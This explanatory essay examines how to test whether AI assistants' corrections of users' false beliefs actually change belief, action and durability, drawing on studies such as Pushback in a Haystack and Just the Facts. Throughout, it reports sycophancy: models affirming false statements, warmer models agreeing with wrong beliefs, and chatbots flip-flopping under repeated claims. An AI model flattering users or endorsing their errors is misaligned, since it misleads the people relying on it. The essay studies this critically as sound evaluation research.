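# Testing whether an AI's corrections work: belief change, action and durability

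## What it means for a correction to work

Users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are sometimes wrong about something, and the assistant can either go along with the mistake or push back. Pushback means any part of the reply that tells the user that a claim, assumption or instruction of theirs is wrong. In most evaluations of pushback, a person or another model reads the reply and records only whether it contains a correction. A smaller body of research examines whether the user came away believing something more accurate, whether they acted on it, and whether they still believed it weeks later.

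Suppose a student preparing for an astronomy exam asks an assistant for search terms and study resources, and mentions that sunspots increase every hundred years. The real cycle is about eleven years. The assistant writes a long answer with textbook chapters, search phrases and a few websites. Halfway through, it says in one sentence that the hundred-year figure does not fit the usual account of solar activity. The student copies three of the search phrases and closes the window.

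A grader would correctly mark that reply as containing a correction, but can't tell from it whether the student now thinks the cycle lasts eleven years. The case is modelled on *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which turned exam questions into false statements and put them into requests like this one. The replies averaged 46.7 lines, with pushback in two or three of those lines, so a reader can easily miss it.

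The student's error is a false premise, an untrue claim that the student takes for granted. The student did not ask how long the cycle is and has no particular reason to look for the answer. A mistaken instruction is an order based on an error, as when a user tells the assistant to book a train that arrives after the meeting has started. The obvious thing to measure after correcting a false premise is what the user believes, while after correcting a mistaken instruction it is what the user does next, since they can withdraw the order or insist on it. *Pushback in a Haystack* deals only with false claims, as does the psychological research on misinformation that most of the concepts below come from.

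### From the reply to the person

The sunspot correction works only if the assistant states it and the student then notices it, understands it, believes it, acts on it, remembers it and ends up better off as a result.

The psychologist William McGuire drew up an early chain of this kind for persuasive messages, and Public Health Ontario's *Health communication message review criteria* (2012) sets it out for people who write health campaigns. It has ten steps, from tuning into a message to deciding to act on it, and storing the message in memory is a separate step from retrieving it at the right moment. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* describes a similar chain for computer security warnings. Users have to notice a warning, attend to it for long enough, understand it, know what to do about it, and later recognise the situations where it applies. One of the examples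 is the padlock icon that browsers displayed on secure websites. Although the icon worked as software, some users in studies had never noticed it, and an eye-tracking experiment found that most did not even look for it.

The more steps a correction depends on, the fewer people will complete them all. If the assistant has stated the correction and 80% of people get through each of the six remaining steps, about 26% reach the end (0.8⁶). The 80% is invented, and Cranor points out that real people skip some steps and repeat others. The student might search for "eleven-year solar cycle" because the phrase was on the list, without noticing that it contradicted them. A designer also can't simply improve each step in turn, because a change that helps with one can hurt another. Public Health Ontario gives the example of fast, flashy messages, which attract attention but get in the way of understanding.

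There is good evidence that people can remember a correction without applying it in their reasoning. In a classic experiment, participants read a series of statements about a warehouse fire, in which an early statement suggests a cause and a later one retracts it. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the procedure and notes that the retracted cause can continue to influence people's reasoning even when they demonstrably remember the correction.

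A correction may also change what people believe more than what they do. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, concluded that misinformation has large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller ones on attitudes and small ones on what people intend to do. That finding concerns falsehoods, but it would be surprising if changes in belief carried over into action much more for corrections than for falsehoods. The statement also gives forgetting as the main reason corrected beliefs drift back. Even specialists find it hard to establish how long a correction lasts. One team studied fact-checks during the 2020 US election and reported effects more than two weeks later. It has since withdrawn that claim, in *Errata for Conceptual Replication of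 Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, but stands by its finding at one week.

McGuire's list ends with the decision to act, which makes sense for a campaign whose sponsors have already settled what is good for the audience. An AI assistant can't assume that its corrections are good for the user. It may "correct" a statement that was true, and a trusting user could then notice, understand, believe, act on and remember the error. A correction may also be accurate but useless, for example if it is about sunspots and the user's exam doesn't cover them. The last step is therefore to check whether the person gained anything.

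### Which evaluation observes which step

| Kind of evaluation | What the researcher records | Step it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Response grading | Whether the text of the reply contains pushback, as scored by people or by another model | Stated |
| Recall question | Whether the person can report what the assistant corrected | Noticed, understood |
| Belief rating | The person's confidence that a statement is true, usually from 0 to 100 | Believed |
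| Uptake | A choice that agrees with the correction, during or just after the exchange | Acted on, at once |
| Follow-through | Action in line with the correction in the person's own life or work | Acted on, later |
| Delayed belief rating | The same rating days or weeks afterwards | Remembered |
| Outcome measure | An exam mark, a sum of money, a state of health | Better off |

Some researchers replace the person with a simulated user, a language model told to play the part. This lets them predict the later steps but not observe any of them.

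A measurement of one step in the table gives some evidence about the steps above it. If a student's belief in the hundred-year cycle drops because of the correction, the student presumably noticed the correction in some form. But if the belief doesn't change, a belief rating alone cannot show whether the student overlooked the correction, misread it, or read it and disagreed, and each of these failures needs a different fix.

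Showing that a belief changed because of the correction takes more than comparing ratings from before and after it. Suppose a group of students rates the statement "Sunspots increase every hundred years" at 70 on average before the exchange and at 45 after it. The pre/post change, the first rating minus the second, is 25 points. The correction may have caused only part of that change, since some students may have grown doubtful because a researcher asked them the same question twice, and others may have picked up the right figure from the reading list.

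Researchers deal with this by randomly assigning participants to get a reply with the correction or a reply without it. Those who get the reply without it are the control group. If the groups are large enough, they will be much alike in knowledge, stubbornness and everything else, so a difference between them afterwards most likely comes from the correction. The treatment effect of the correction is the change in the corrected group minus the change in the control group. If the control group also starts at 70 and falls to 60, its change is 10 points, and the treatment effect is 25 − 10 = 15 points.

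How effective a correction appears depends on what the control group receives. *Pushback in a Haystack* randomly assigned 300 paid online participants to four kinds of reply: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, and affirmation alone. Participants rated the accuracy of each false statement from 1 to 5 before and after reading. The affirmation-only group is the closest to a control group, but it is not neutral. A reply that endorses a falsehood may well strengthen belief in it, which would make pushback look more effective than it would in comparison with a reply that did not address the falsehood.

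### Lower than before, or as if it had never happened

A treatment effect of 15 points means that the correction lowered belief in the statement, but the corrected students still rate it at 45. Students who had never come across the hundred-year claim and had only a vague idea about sunspots might rate it at 20. The corrected students are 25 points above that, so they still look badly misinformed.

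"The correction worked" can mean that belief fell compared with people who got no correction, or that belief returned to where it would be had the person never heard the falsehood. Suppose average belief is 20 among people who never met the falsehood (N), 60 among those who met it and got no correction (F), and 45 among those who met it and then got the correction (C). The correction effect, F − C, is 15, so the correction worked by the first definition. The persistence of the misinformation, C − N, is 25, so the correction failed by the second. Psychologists call this persistence the continued-influence effect, and van der Linden and colleagues describe it as robust.

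A dispute over one meta-analysis shows how much the verdict on corrections can depend on what counts as working. A meta-analysis statistically pools the results of many studies. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published one on corrections of false claims about science. Its abstract reported that "attempts to debunk science-relevant misinformation were, on average, not successful". The corrected version, which draws on 75 studies and 245 effect sizes, gives a debunking effect of d = 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26), where d is the difference between averages in standard deviations. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. Many readers concluded that correcting people about science is largely pointless.

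The 0.11 has an unusual construction. Chan and Albarracín collected correction effects (F − C) and persistence effects (C − N), put a minus sign in front of the persistence effects, and pooled the lot. If one experiment supplies both, a simple average of the two comes to

((F − C) − (C − N)) / 2 = (F + N) / 2 − C.

This is zero when C lies halfway between F and N, so a correction that undoes half the damage would produce a pooled effect of zero. In the sunspot example, the formula gives −5, although the correction lowered belief by 15 points.

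Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, attributed the null result to this pooling of two distinct kinds of effect. Simmons (2025) had made the same objection some months earlier in *Meaningless Means #4*, using the example of someone who hopes to lose ten pounds on a diet and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect. When Simmons analysed the two kinds separately, the correction effect was 0.48 and the reversed persistence effect was −0.39. Chan and Albarracín, using a different statistical model, get 0.39 and −0.34. Both effects are clearly distinguishable from zero under either model, which means that people revise their beliefs, but only partly.

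In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend pooling correction effects with persistence, the belief that remains after a correction. They argue that debunking a claim means falsifying it, not merely reducing belief in it, so a measure of debunking should count the remaining belief. Pooling also let them use all the experiments to study their preregistered question, which was what makes corrections stronger or weaker. Only 28% of the experiments reported both effects, while 45% reported only the correction effect and 27% only persistence. Their third reason concerns publication bias, the tendency of some results to go unpublished. Weak effects seemed to be missing from both the studies of correction and the studies of persistence, but the spread of the combined results looked roughly symmetrical.

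The first reason is fair, and it is the central issue. The other two are weaker. Because the experiments differ in what they report, the pooled number depends on how many researchers chose to measure each outcome. Simmons notes that the number is positive largely because the dataset contains more correction effects, and that equal numbers of each effect would bring it even closer to zero (the plain average of 0.48 and −0.39 is 0.045). That shift has nothing to do with how people respond to corrections. As for bias, two lopsided sets of results can look symmetrical when combined without either becoming more trustworthy. The reply also treats a negative debunking effect as backfiring, which seems to be a mistake. Backfiring ordinarily means that belief rises after a correction, but in the sunspot example the score is negative and belief falls.

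Errors in the data had little to do with the dispute. Simmons reports that Chan and Albarracín found mistakes in the coding of their effect sizes. Correcting them lowered the debunking effect from 0.19 to 0.11 but did not change the main conclusion. Hu, Lu and Yang, in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the data and code that Chan and Albarracín had provided and confirmed the main results. Even the disagreement about how others had cited the paper depended on how the effect was defined. Butler and colleagues estimated that 35% of the citing papers they reviewed, 18 of 52, used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín accepted only six of the same 52, and rejected several because they referred to the debunking effect rather than the correction effect.

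The two camps largely agree on the facts. In their response to Simmons, Chan and Albarracín wrote that nobody should read the average as showing that corrections have no success. Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of the critics, both signed the consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues, according to which debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them. The critics have the stronger case about the headline, since a reader who sees "not successful" will think that corrections did not change belief. But Chan and Albarracín are right that a reduction in a false belief may be too small to change what anyone does, which the critics' preferred measure does not capture.

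N is harder to measure in tests of AI assistants. In a laboratory study, the researcher usually supplies the falsehood and can withhold it from some participants to find N. A real user has already encountered the falsehood, and no experiment can establish what that person would have believed without it. An evaluation with real users and a proper control group can therefore measure F − C directly, but N has to come from other people or from falsehoods invented for the test. A correction can also lower belief below N. The students who had never heard the hundred-year claim gave it a 20 because they did not know the answer, whereas a student who has learned the eleven-year figure should rate the claim close to zero.

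## What grading the reply shows and what it misses

Response grading, which scores only the text of the reply, avoids these problems with baselines, because there is no user whose earlier belief matters.

### How response grading works

The evaluator first needs a set of false statements. *Pushback in a Haystack* made its set from a multilingual version of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Filling the gap in a question with each of its four options gives three false statements and one true one. The true statements are useful too, because without them a model that objects to everything would get a perfect score. The researchers used 179 questions in each of five languages (English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba), giving 2,685 false statements.

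Each statement goes into a prompt template, a fixed message with a gap for the statement. In one template, the user asks whether the statement is true. In another, a student revising for an exam asks for search terms, and in the third, a professor asks for academic papers. Both mention the false statement as background, and the student may add that it came from a textbook, a teacher, a friend or the internet. Most of the seven models in the study pushed back less when the user wanted something other than a fact-check, and less when the statement was attributed to a textbook than to a friend. A high score on "Is this true?" is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to the sunspot student, who doesn't ask whether the statement is true.

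Next, someone has to label each reply, sometimes with a plain yes or no. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. Even a yes-or-no label needs a careful definition. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, describes an evaluation called SycEval that found sycophancy in 58.19% of interactions. SycEval counts a model as sycophantic if it gives way to a user, whether the user is wrong or right. Anyone studying failed corrections needs a separate rate for cases where the user is wrong.

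*Pushback in a Haystack* had seven models, eleven versions of the prompt and 2,685 false statements, which makes more than 200,000 combinations. Nobody is going to read that many replies, so a language model does the labelling and people check a sample of its work. Simple percentage agreement would be a poor check, because pushback takes up so little of a reply. Suppose a reply has 47 lines and three of them contain pushback. A useless judge that never finds any pushback still agrees with a careful human on 44 of the 47 lines, or 94%. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa:

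κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of lines on which the two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1. The useless judge gets 0 because it agrees on 44 of the 47 lines, the same number expected by chance.

### The advantages of needing no participants

Response grading is fast, and an evaluator can rerun the same statements and templates on every new model, so it suits comparisons between models that differ in one respect. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a study in which models trained to sound warmer were around 40% more likely to agree with users' incorrect beliefs. The researchers also trained models to sound colder, as a control, and concluded that warmth itself was the cause. Running the study with human participants would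 have meant recruiting a new group for every version of every model.

Grading replies can also pick up failures that are too rare for a study of people to detect. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which the user kept repeating the same false statement. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of the replies affirmed it, and some models went back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. A rate of 0.08% is one reply in 1,250, so a study with a few hundred participants would probably never see one. The test also shows that some weaknesses of response grading come from using short tests, and an evaluator can fix those by grading longer conversations.

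Finally, evaluators can test a remedy in an afternoon or so. *Pushback in a Haystack* tried starting the model's output with "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue. In a random sample of 500 prompts per model and language, this increased pushback against false statements, though some of the increase came with more objections to true ones.

Response grading is cheap per reply, but there are usually enough replies to make the total expensive. The researchers put the cost for their two commercial models at around $13,000, whereas 300 participants at $4.50 each cost $1,350 before fees.

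### What the seven models wrote

*Pushback in a Haystack* labels individual phrases in a reply as one of four types, whereas most earlier work gave the whole reply a single label. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash assigned the labels, and ten native speakers, two for each language, labelled 1,000 lines to check its labels. The table gives an example of each type, with the agreement score (kappa) for the English lines.

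| Phrase type | Example | Two people | Judge and each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | "is false" | 0.88 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Indirect pushback | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" | 0.80 | 0.66–0.69 |
| Praise | "excellent and insightful" | 0.88 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Confirmation | "validates your finding" | 0.71 | 0.72–0.74 |

Averaged over the four types, agreement between the judge and the human annotators ranged from 0.67 in Yoruba to 0.78 in English, and agreement between the annotators was at least 0.80 in every language. These figures are respectable, but the judge is weakest on indirect pushback, the type that matters most for the paper's argument. The check may also make the judge look slightly better than it is. Gemini 3.5 Flash helped select the lines that the annotators saw, so phrases it tends to miss may be under-represented. In the four languages other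 than English, annotators started from the lead annotator's labels on a translation, which could have made them more likely to agree with one another.

Across the two templates in which the user wants resources, 65.3% of the replies contained some pushback. An evaluator using a yes-or-no label would have recorded only that figure. But 45% of the replies that pushed back, or 29.4% of all replies to these templates, also affirmed the false statement through praise or confirmation, usually before disagreeing with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed pushback with affirmation in 60.1% of its replies. Explicit refutation typically appeared in fewer than half of the replies that pushed back, and in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba most of those replies pushed back only indirectly.

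The labels also miss corrections that contradict the user with facts alone. The researchers left these out because the subject matter was often too technical for the annotators to identify them reliably. If an assistant told the sunspot student to search for "eleven-year solar cycle" and made no comment on the hundred-year figure, the reply would count as having no pushback. The true share of replies containing a correction may therefore be higher than 65.3%, though it is unclear how much a correction like that would help the student.

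### What 300 readers took from the replies

To test whether the phrasing affected people, the researchers recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Participants had to pretend to be the student. They rated the accuracy of the false statement, read the reply, listed the three best search terms in it, rated how clear and helpful it was, and then rated the statement again. The search-term task disguised the study's purpose and gave participants a student's reason to read the reply, which is to get something other than a correction.

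The replies were real ones from the first part of the study. Each participant read five, all of the same kind:

- *Explicit refutation:* several phrases calling the statement wrong, with no affirmation.
- *Indirect pushback:* one or two lines of it, with no affirmation.
- *Affirmation, then indirect pushback:* at least two affirming phrases before the pushback.
- *Affirmation only:* at least two affirming phrases and no pushback.

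Among English and German speakers, the four groups' accuracy ratings fell in the order the researchers had expected, but only explicit refutation reliably lowered them. Even after explicit refutation, in which the reply used several phrases to reject the false statement, people rated the statement somewhat or very inaccurate less than half the time (46.7% for English speakers and 43.8% for German speakers). After indirect pushback, the figures were 28.7% and 28.6%.

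The 46.7% is only a rough guide to how much belief changed, because it is a share of the second ratings. It includes people who doubted the statement from the start and leaves out anyone who moved from "very accurate" to the middle of the scale. The gap between the groups, 18 points in English and about 15 in German, is more informative because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. But with four groups per language, each group had only about 25 people and 125 ratings. If all the ratings were independent, the margin of error on the English gap would be about 12 points either way. It is probably larger, because each person gave five ratings and those are not independent.

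The experiment also can't separate the effect of plainer pushback from the effect of more pushback. The explicit replies had to contain several refuting phrases, while the indirect ones had at most two lines of pushback. Since the researchers picked existing replies instead of writing their own, the replies will have differed in other ways too, such as how well they explained the subject. Changing "is an oversimplification" to "is false" might therefore not be enough.

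The test was also easier for the models because the researchers chose only replies with the relevant phrases in the first fifth of the text and avoided very long replies. A sentence halfway down a long answer, like the one about sunspots, would presumably do worse.

In the Chinese results, by contrast, only the group that read affirmation followed by indirect pushback changed its ratings significantly. It is too early to attribute this to Chinese speakers being more used to indirect criticism and quicker to notice it, though the paper cites research along those lines when it discusses how the models write. The Chinese-speaking participants had more education on average and read different replies about a partly different set of statements, and each Chinese group had only about 25 people. Still, the result suggests that evaluators shouldn't assume a style of pushback that works in English will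 work in other languages.

A larger worry is that the participants may never have believed the statements. The researchers showed them a claim about, say, statistics or medicine and asked how accurate it seemed. Many people would have been guessing. Someone who already thinks a statement is probably false has little belief left to correct, which would make pushback look weak. But someone with no attachment to a claim may give it up more easily than a student who has had it in their notes all term, which would make pushback look strong. It is hard to tell which effect is larger. The researchers point out that Prolific workers have an incentive to pay attention, so real students might notice even less.

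Participants rated accuracy a second time on the page right after the reply, and there was no later follow-up. A follow-up would have needed a different design, because the study ended with a message telling everyone that all the statements were inaccurate. Anyone who gave the right answer a month later might have been remembering that message.

### Disagreement with and without facts

The phrase labels leave out facts, and research on political opinions suggests that facts may account for most of a reply's effect. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers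 had instructed the chatbot to validate the participant's views on gun control, instructed it to question them, or given it no instructions. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation.

The validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points, according to Iyer, and the disagreeable one made them less extreme by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The chatbot without instructions had no significant effect on extremity. Disagreement therefore changed attitudes in the expected direction, but only slightly. The validating and disagreeable chatbots had opposite instructions, and any competent grader could tell their transcripts apart, yet the resulting attitudes differed in extremity by only about five points.

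The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, tested validating and disagreeable chatbots, each in a version that offered facts and a version that did not. When the chatbots offered facts, the validating one again left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one did. When they did not, there was no difference. A grader who recorded only whether the chatbot disagreed would give both disagreeable versions the same mark. A label for corrections should therefore also record whether the reply gives the user a reason to change their mind, which the annotators in *Pushback in a Haystack* found too difficult to label.

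These experiments measure changes in political attitudes rather than the correction of factual errors, and someone's opinion on gun control can become milder without becoming more accurate. But Rathje and colleagues did find a problem that grading the replies would miss. People consistently preferred the validating chatbots and thought them unbiased, while they considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. A company could therefore drive away the users who most needed correcting by improving its pushback score.

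### Right answers that users did not take away

The widest gap between what a model can write and what people get out of it was found in a medical study. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to imagine having it at home. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed possible conditions and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search.

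When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

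The transcripts partly show where the information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model. Part of the fall from 94.9% therefore happened before the model gave its advice, often because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The rest of the fall happened after the model had named the condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

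Grading replies to neatly written prompts would give a score of about 95%, while grading the real conversations would give roughly 70%. The second figure is much more realistic, but it is still about twice what the participants achieved. Better prompts can close part of the gap, but grading replies can't show whether the user picked the right suggestion out of two or three.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They selected 236 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset to match the conditions in their scenarios. The models' scores on those questions were largely unrelated to how well their users did, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its users scored below 20%. They then replaced the participants with simulated users playing the patient. Across 300 conversations, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7%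 of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both better than real people. They were also far too consistent, because in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated users either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one.

The scenarios that were hard for simulated users were mostly not the ones that were hard for people. If they had been, the simulations could have been useful even with inaccurate average scores. A regression coefficient of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference between two scenarios for simulated users went with a ten-point difference for people. The coefficient was between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action. For identifying conditions there was no relationship, with coefficients between −0.17 and −0.01.

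The study is limited as evidence about corrections because its participants didn't start with a false belief. It measures how well people take in advice, which is only part of what a correction requires. Participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone with a real headache of that kind might ask more questions. The data come from August to October 2024, and later models are much more capable. But better medical knowledge alone would not help much, because these models were already at 94.9%. To improve the results, models would have to ask users for the missing details and make the most important suggestion hard to overlook.

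### When a text grade is enough

Grading the reply's text is enough to show that a model failed to push back. If the reply contains no correction, the user has nothing to notice, so the evaluator can report a failure without recruiting participants. But the grader has to count replies that correct the user just by stating the facts, without saying the user is wrong, or some replies will be wrongly marked as failures.

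Grading the reply is also enough for many decisions during development. A team can check whether last week's training made its model more likely to agree with false claims by comparing the old and new versions on the same prompts, as the Oxford researchers did with warm and cold models. This is safe as long as the replies that push back are similar in both versions. If the new version pushes back more often but in vaguer language, its score will rise even though it could easily have less effect on users.

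When a user gives a mistaken instruction, an assistant can sometimes prevent the mistake without convincing the user of anything. For example, a user might tell an assistant to book a train that arrives after the meeting has started. If the assistant holds off booking and asks for confirmation, a log of its actions shows that it prevented the immediate mistake.

The hardest case is a team that wants to compare ways of pushing back, such as plain and tactful wording, but can't run a study with people every time. A text grade could stand in for the effect on users if earlier experiments, in the same language and with similar users, had shown that the feature it measures predicts that effect. Doctors rely on blood pressure in much the same way, because trials have linked lowering it to fewer strokes. Explicit refutation is the best candidate so far for such a feature in English and German, but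 the evidence is one small experiment with ratings taken minutes apart. The Chinese results are a reason to test it before relying on it in other languages.

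## Measuring belief before and after the exchange

To link the wording of a reply to its effect on people, researchers need to measure what those people believe. They usually ask for a belief rating from 0 to 100 before the exchange and again just after it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used belief ratings in two experiments with 2,193 American adults who each believed a conspiracy theory, and found that talking to an AI that argued against the theory lowered their confidence in it. This was in one respect an easier test than correcting the sunspot student, because the correction took up the whole conversation and nobody could overlook it. The paper is still a very good guide to the method, because the researchers varied both how they measured belief and what the AI wrote.

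### The procedure

The experiments follow seven steps, which Costello and colleagues adapted from their own 2024 study:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory that they find credible and then, on a new page, explains what led them to it.
2. A language model condenses the two answers into a single sentence that someone could rate as true or false.
3. The participant says whether the sentence is an accurate summary of their view.
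4. The participant rates their confidence in the sentence from 0 to 100.
5. The survey software assigns the participant to a condition at random.
6. The participant has three rounds of chat with an AI, whose instructions depend on the condition.
7. The participant rates the same sentence again on the same scale.

Steps 3 and 4 were on the same page. In the first experiment, random assignment came before step 1 because one of the conditions changed the order of the later steps. The second experiment used the order above, which is safer because a condition that hasn't been assigned yet can't affect the first rating or who drops out before giving it.

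The analysis left out people whose answers did not describe a conspiracy theory and people who rated their own theory below 50, since they had little belief to correct. In the second experiment it also left out 88 people who said the summary was inaccurate.

### Scale, wording and timing

The slider ran from "definitely false" at 0 through "uncertain" at 50 to "definitely true" at 100, with "probably false" and "probably true" in between. This scale can register a drop from 95 to 80, which a yes-or-no question would miss. The labels are meant to give the numbers a shared meaning, but people still use the scale differently. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2022) tried teaching survey respondents to use a certainty scale. Respondents read four short stories about someone answering a question on the price of gas, guessed how certain that person was, and then learned which point on the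 scale fitted best and why. The exercise took 60 to 90 seconds and made ratings of false beliefs more stable from one survey to the next, by about 40%.

A 50 on a belief slider can mean that the person finds the evidence balanced, has no idea, or never touched the slider. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) used a slider that could not rest at 50, so everyone had to lean one way. But this makes people who don't know pick a side, and a drift from 51 to 49 then looks like a change of mind. A slider with no handle until the person clicks on it would show who never answered, without forcing undecided people to lean.

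When Wu and colleagues asked for the second rating, they also marked each person's first rating on the scale. Someone who hasn't changed their mind can then return to exactly the same point, which removes some noise. But people can tell from the mark that the researcher is interested in whether their rating changes. Costello and colleagues did not show the earlier number, although their second question did refer to the statement participants had "suggested" at the start.

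Researchers can write the statements that participants rate, or build them from what participants say. Fixed statements let researchers compare participants and check how consistently people answer each one, but many participants will have no view on a statement that someone else wrote. A theory that participants bring up themselves is more likely to be something they believe. A false premise in a message to an AI assistant is similar, because the user wrote it unprompted. However, each participant then rates a different sentence, which a language model has written to summarise their belief. Costello and colleagues instructed the model to add no judgement and to phrase the sentence so that the participant would agree with it. In the first experiment, 5.6% of participants in the conditions that used the standard procedure called the summary inaccurate.

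The model's sentence can also contain too much. If it reads "The moon landing was fake because the flag waved without wind," a participant who learns that the flag had a horizontal rod along the top might lower their rating a lot and still think the landing was fake. One condition of the first experiment therefore left the participant's evidence out of the sentence.

In another condition, people rated the theory before explaining why they believed it, instead of after. Explaining a belief can make people notice gaps in it or talk themselves further into it, and either would distort the first rating. The average first rating was 82.5 in this condition and 80.5 in the standard order, a difference small enough to be chance.

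Neither condition deals with a problem specific to false premises. If a researcher asks the sunspot student to rate "Sunspots increase every hundred years" before showing them a reply, the student will probably look for sunspots in it and notice a correction they might otherwise have missed. One remedy is to hide the statement among others. *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) mixed 21 false statements with 21 true ones, though its purpose was to avoid biasing people towards answering "true" or "false". The other remedy is to drop the first rating and compare only the second ratings of the corrected group and the control group. Random assignment makes that comparison fair, but it needs more participants, as the formulas show.

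### The formulas

As before, the pre/post change is the first rating minus the second, and the treatment effect is the average change in the corrected group minus the average change in the control group. Researchers often prefer a regression of the second rating on the first rating and the condition:

second rating = a + b × first rating + c × correction + error.

Here "correction" is 1 for people who got the correction and 0 for the control group. c is the expected difference in the second rating between a corrected and an uncorrected person who gave the same first rating. It is negative when the correction lowers belief, so the treatment effect is −c.

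The regression includes the simpler methods as special cases. Fixing b at 1 gives the subtraction above, because moving the first rating to the left-hand side turns that side into the change in rating. Fixing b at 0 ignores the first rating and compares only the second ratings. Estimating b from the data usually gives the most precise answer, because the first rating then explains as much of the variation between people as it can, leaving less to obscure the effect of the correction. A researcher who doesn't ask the first question loses that precision.

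When each person rates several statements, the ratings are not independent, which was a weakness of the reader experiment in *Pushback in a Haystack*. Wu and colleagues had 304 participants each judge two dozen claims, and included a term in the regression for each participant and another for each claim. These terms account for some people changing their beliefs more than others and some claims being harder to give up.

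Average change also treats a move from 95 to 80 like a move from 55 to 40, although only the second takes someone from believing to disbelieving. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate two numbers. They subtract 50 from each rating, so that belief is positive and disbelief negative, and let s be 1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if it disputes it. Then

belief shift = s × (second rating − first rating),

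and a belief switch occurs when the two ratings have opposite signs. Both moves are shifts of 15 points towards an AI that disputes the claim, but only the move from 55 to 40 is a switch.

Their data also show why it's worth asking people what they thought the AI's position was. In 19.3% of cases, participants moved away from the AI's position, which looks like defiance. When the researchers used the position participants *thought* the AI had taken, the figure dropped to 12.2%, so more than a third of the apparent defiance came from misreading. The researchers asked about the AI's position before taking the second rating. An evaluator testing indirect pushback should ask after that rating, because the question could prompt people to reread the reply more carefully.

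### Study 1: changing one feature at a time

In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, 1,290 participants talked to GPT-4. In the Baseline condition, GPT-4 was instructed to persuade the participant with reasons and evidence. Each of the other conditions differed from the Baseline in one way.

| Condition | What was different | People | Average drop (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
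| Baseline | – | 333 | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had instructions to inform, not to persuade | 127 | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Concise | The AI wrote about half as much | 137 | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| No Facts | The AI called the theory false but had to avoid evidence and reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |
| Overt | Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
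| Adversarial | The instructions presented the chat as a debate | 131 | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated sentence left out the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| Belief-First Rating | People gave the first rating before explaining their reasons | 137 | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |

Only No Facts clearly differed from Baseline. Without evidence, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think of the victims. The No Facts conversations contained 0.7 specific factual claims on average, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. The result fits the gun-control experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which disagreeing chatbots had a distinct effect only when they offered facts. It is also a problem for response grading. The No Facts replies stated outright that the theory was false,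 so a grader looking for explicit refutation would pass them, even though they changed belief only about a third as much as the Baseline replies.

The two conditions that changed the measurement gave much the same result as Baseline, so the drop is unlikely to come mainly from people conceding a detail in the rated sentence, or from rating a belief just after explaining it.

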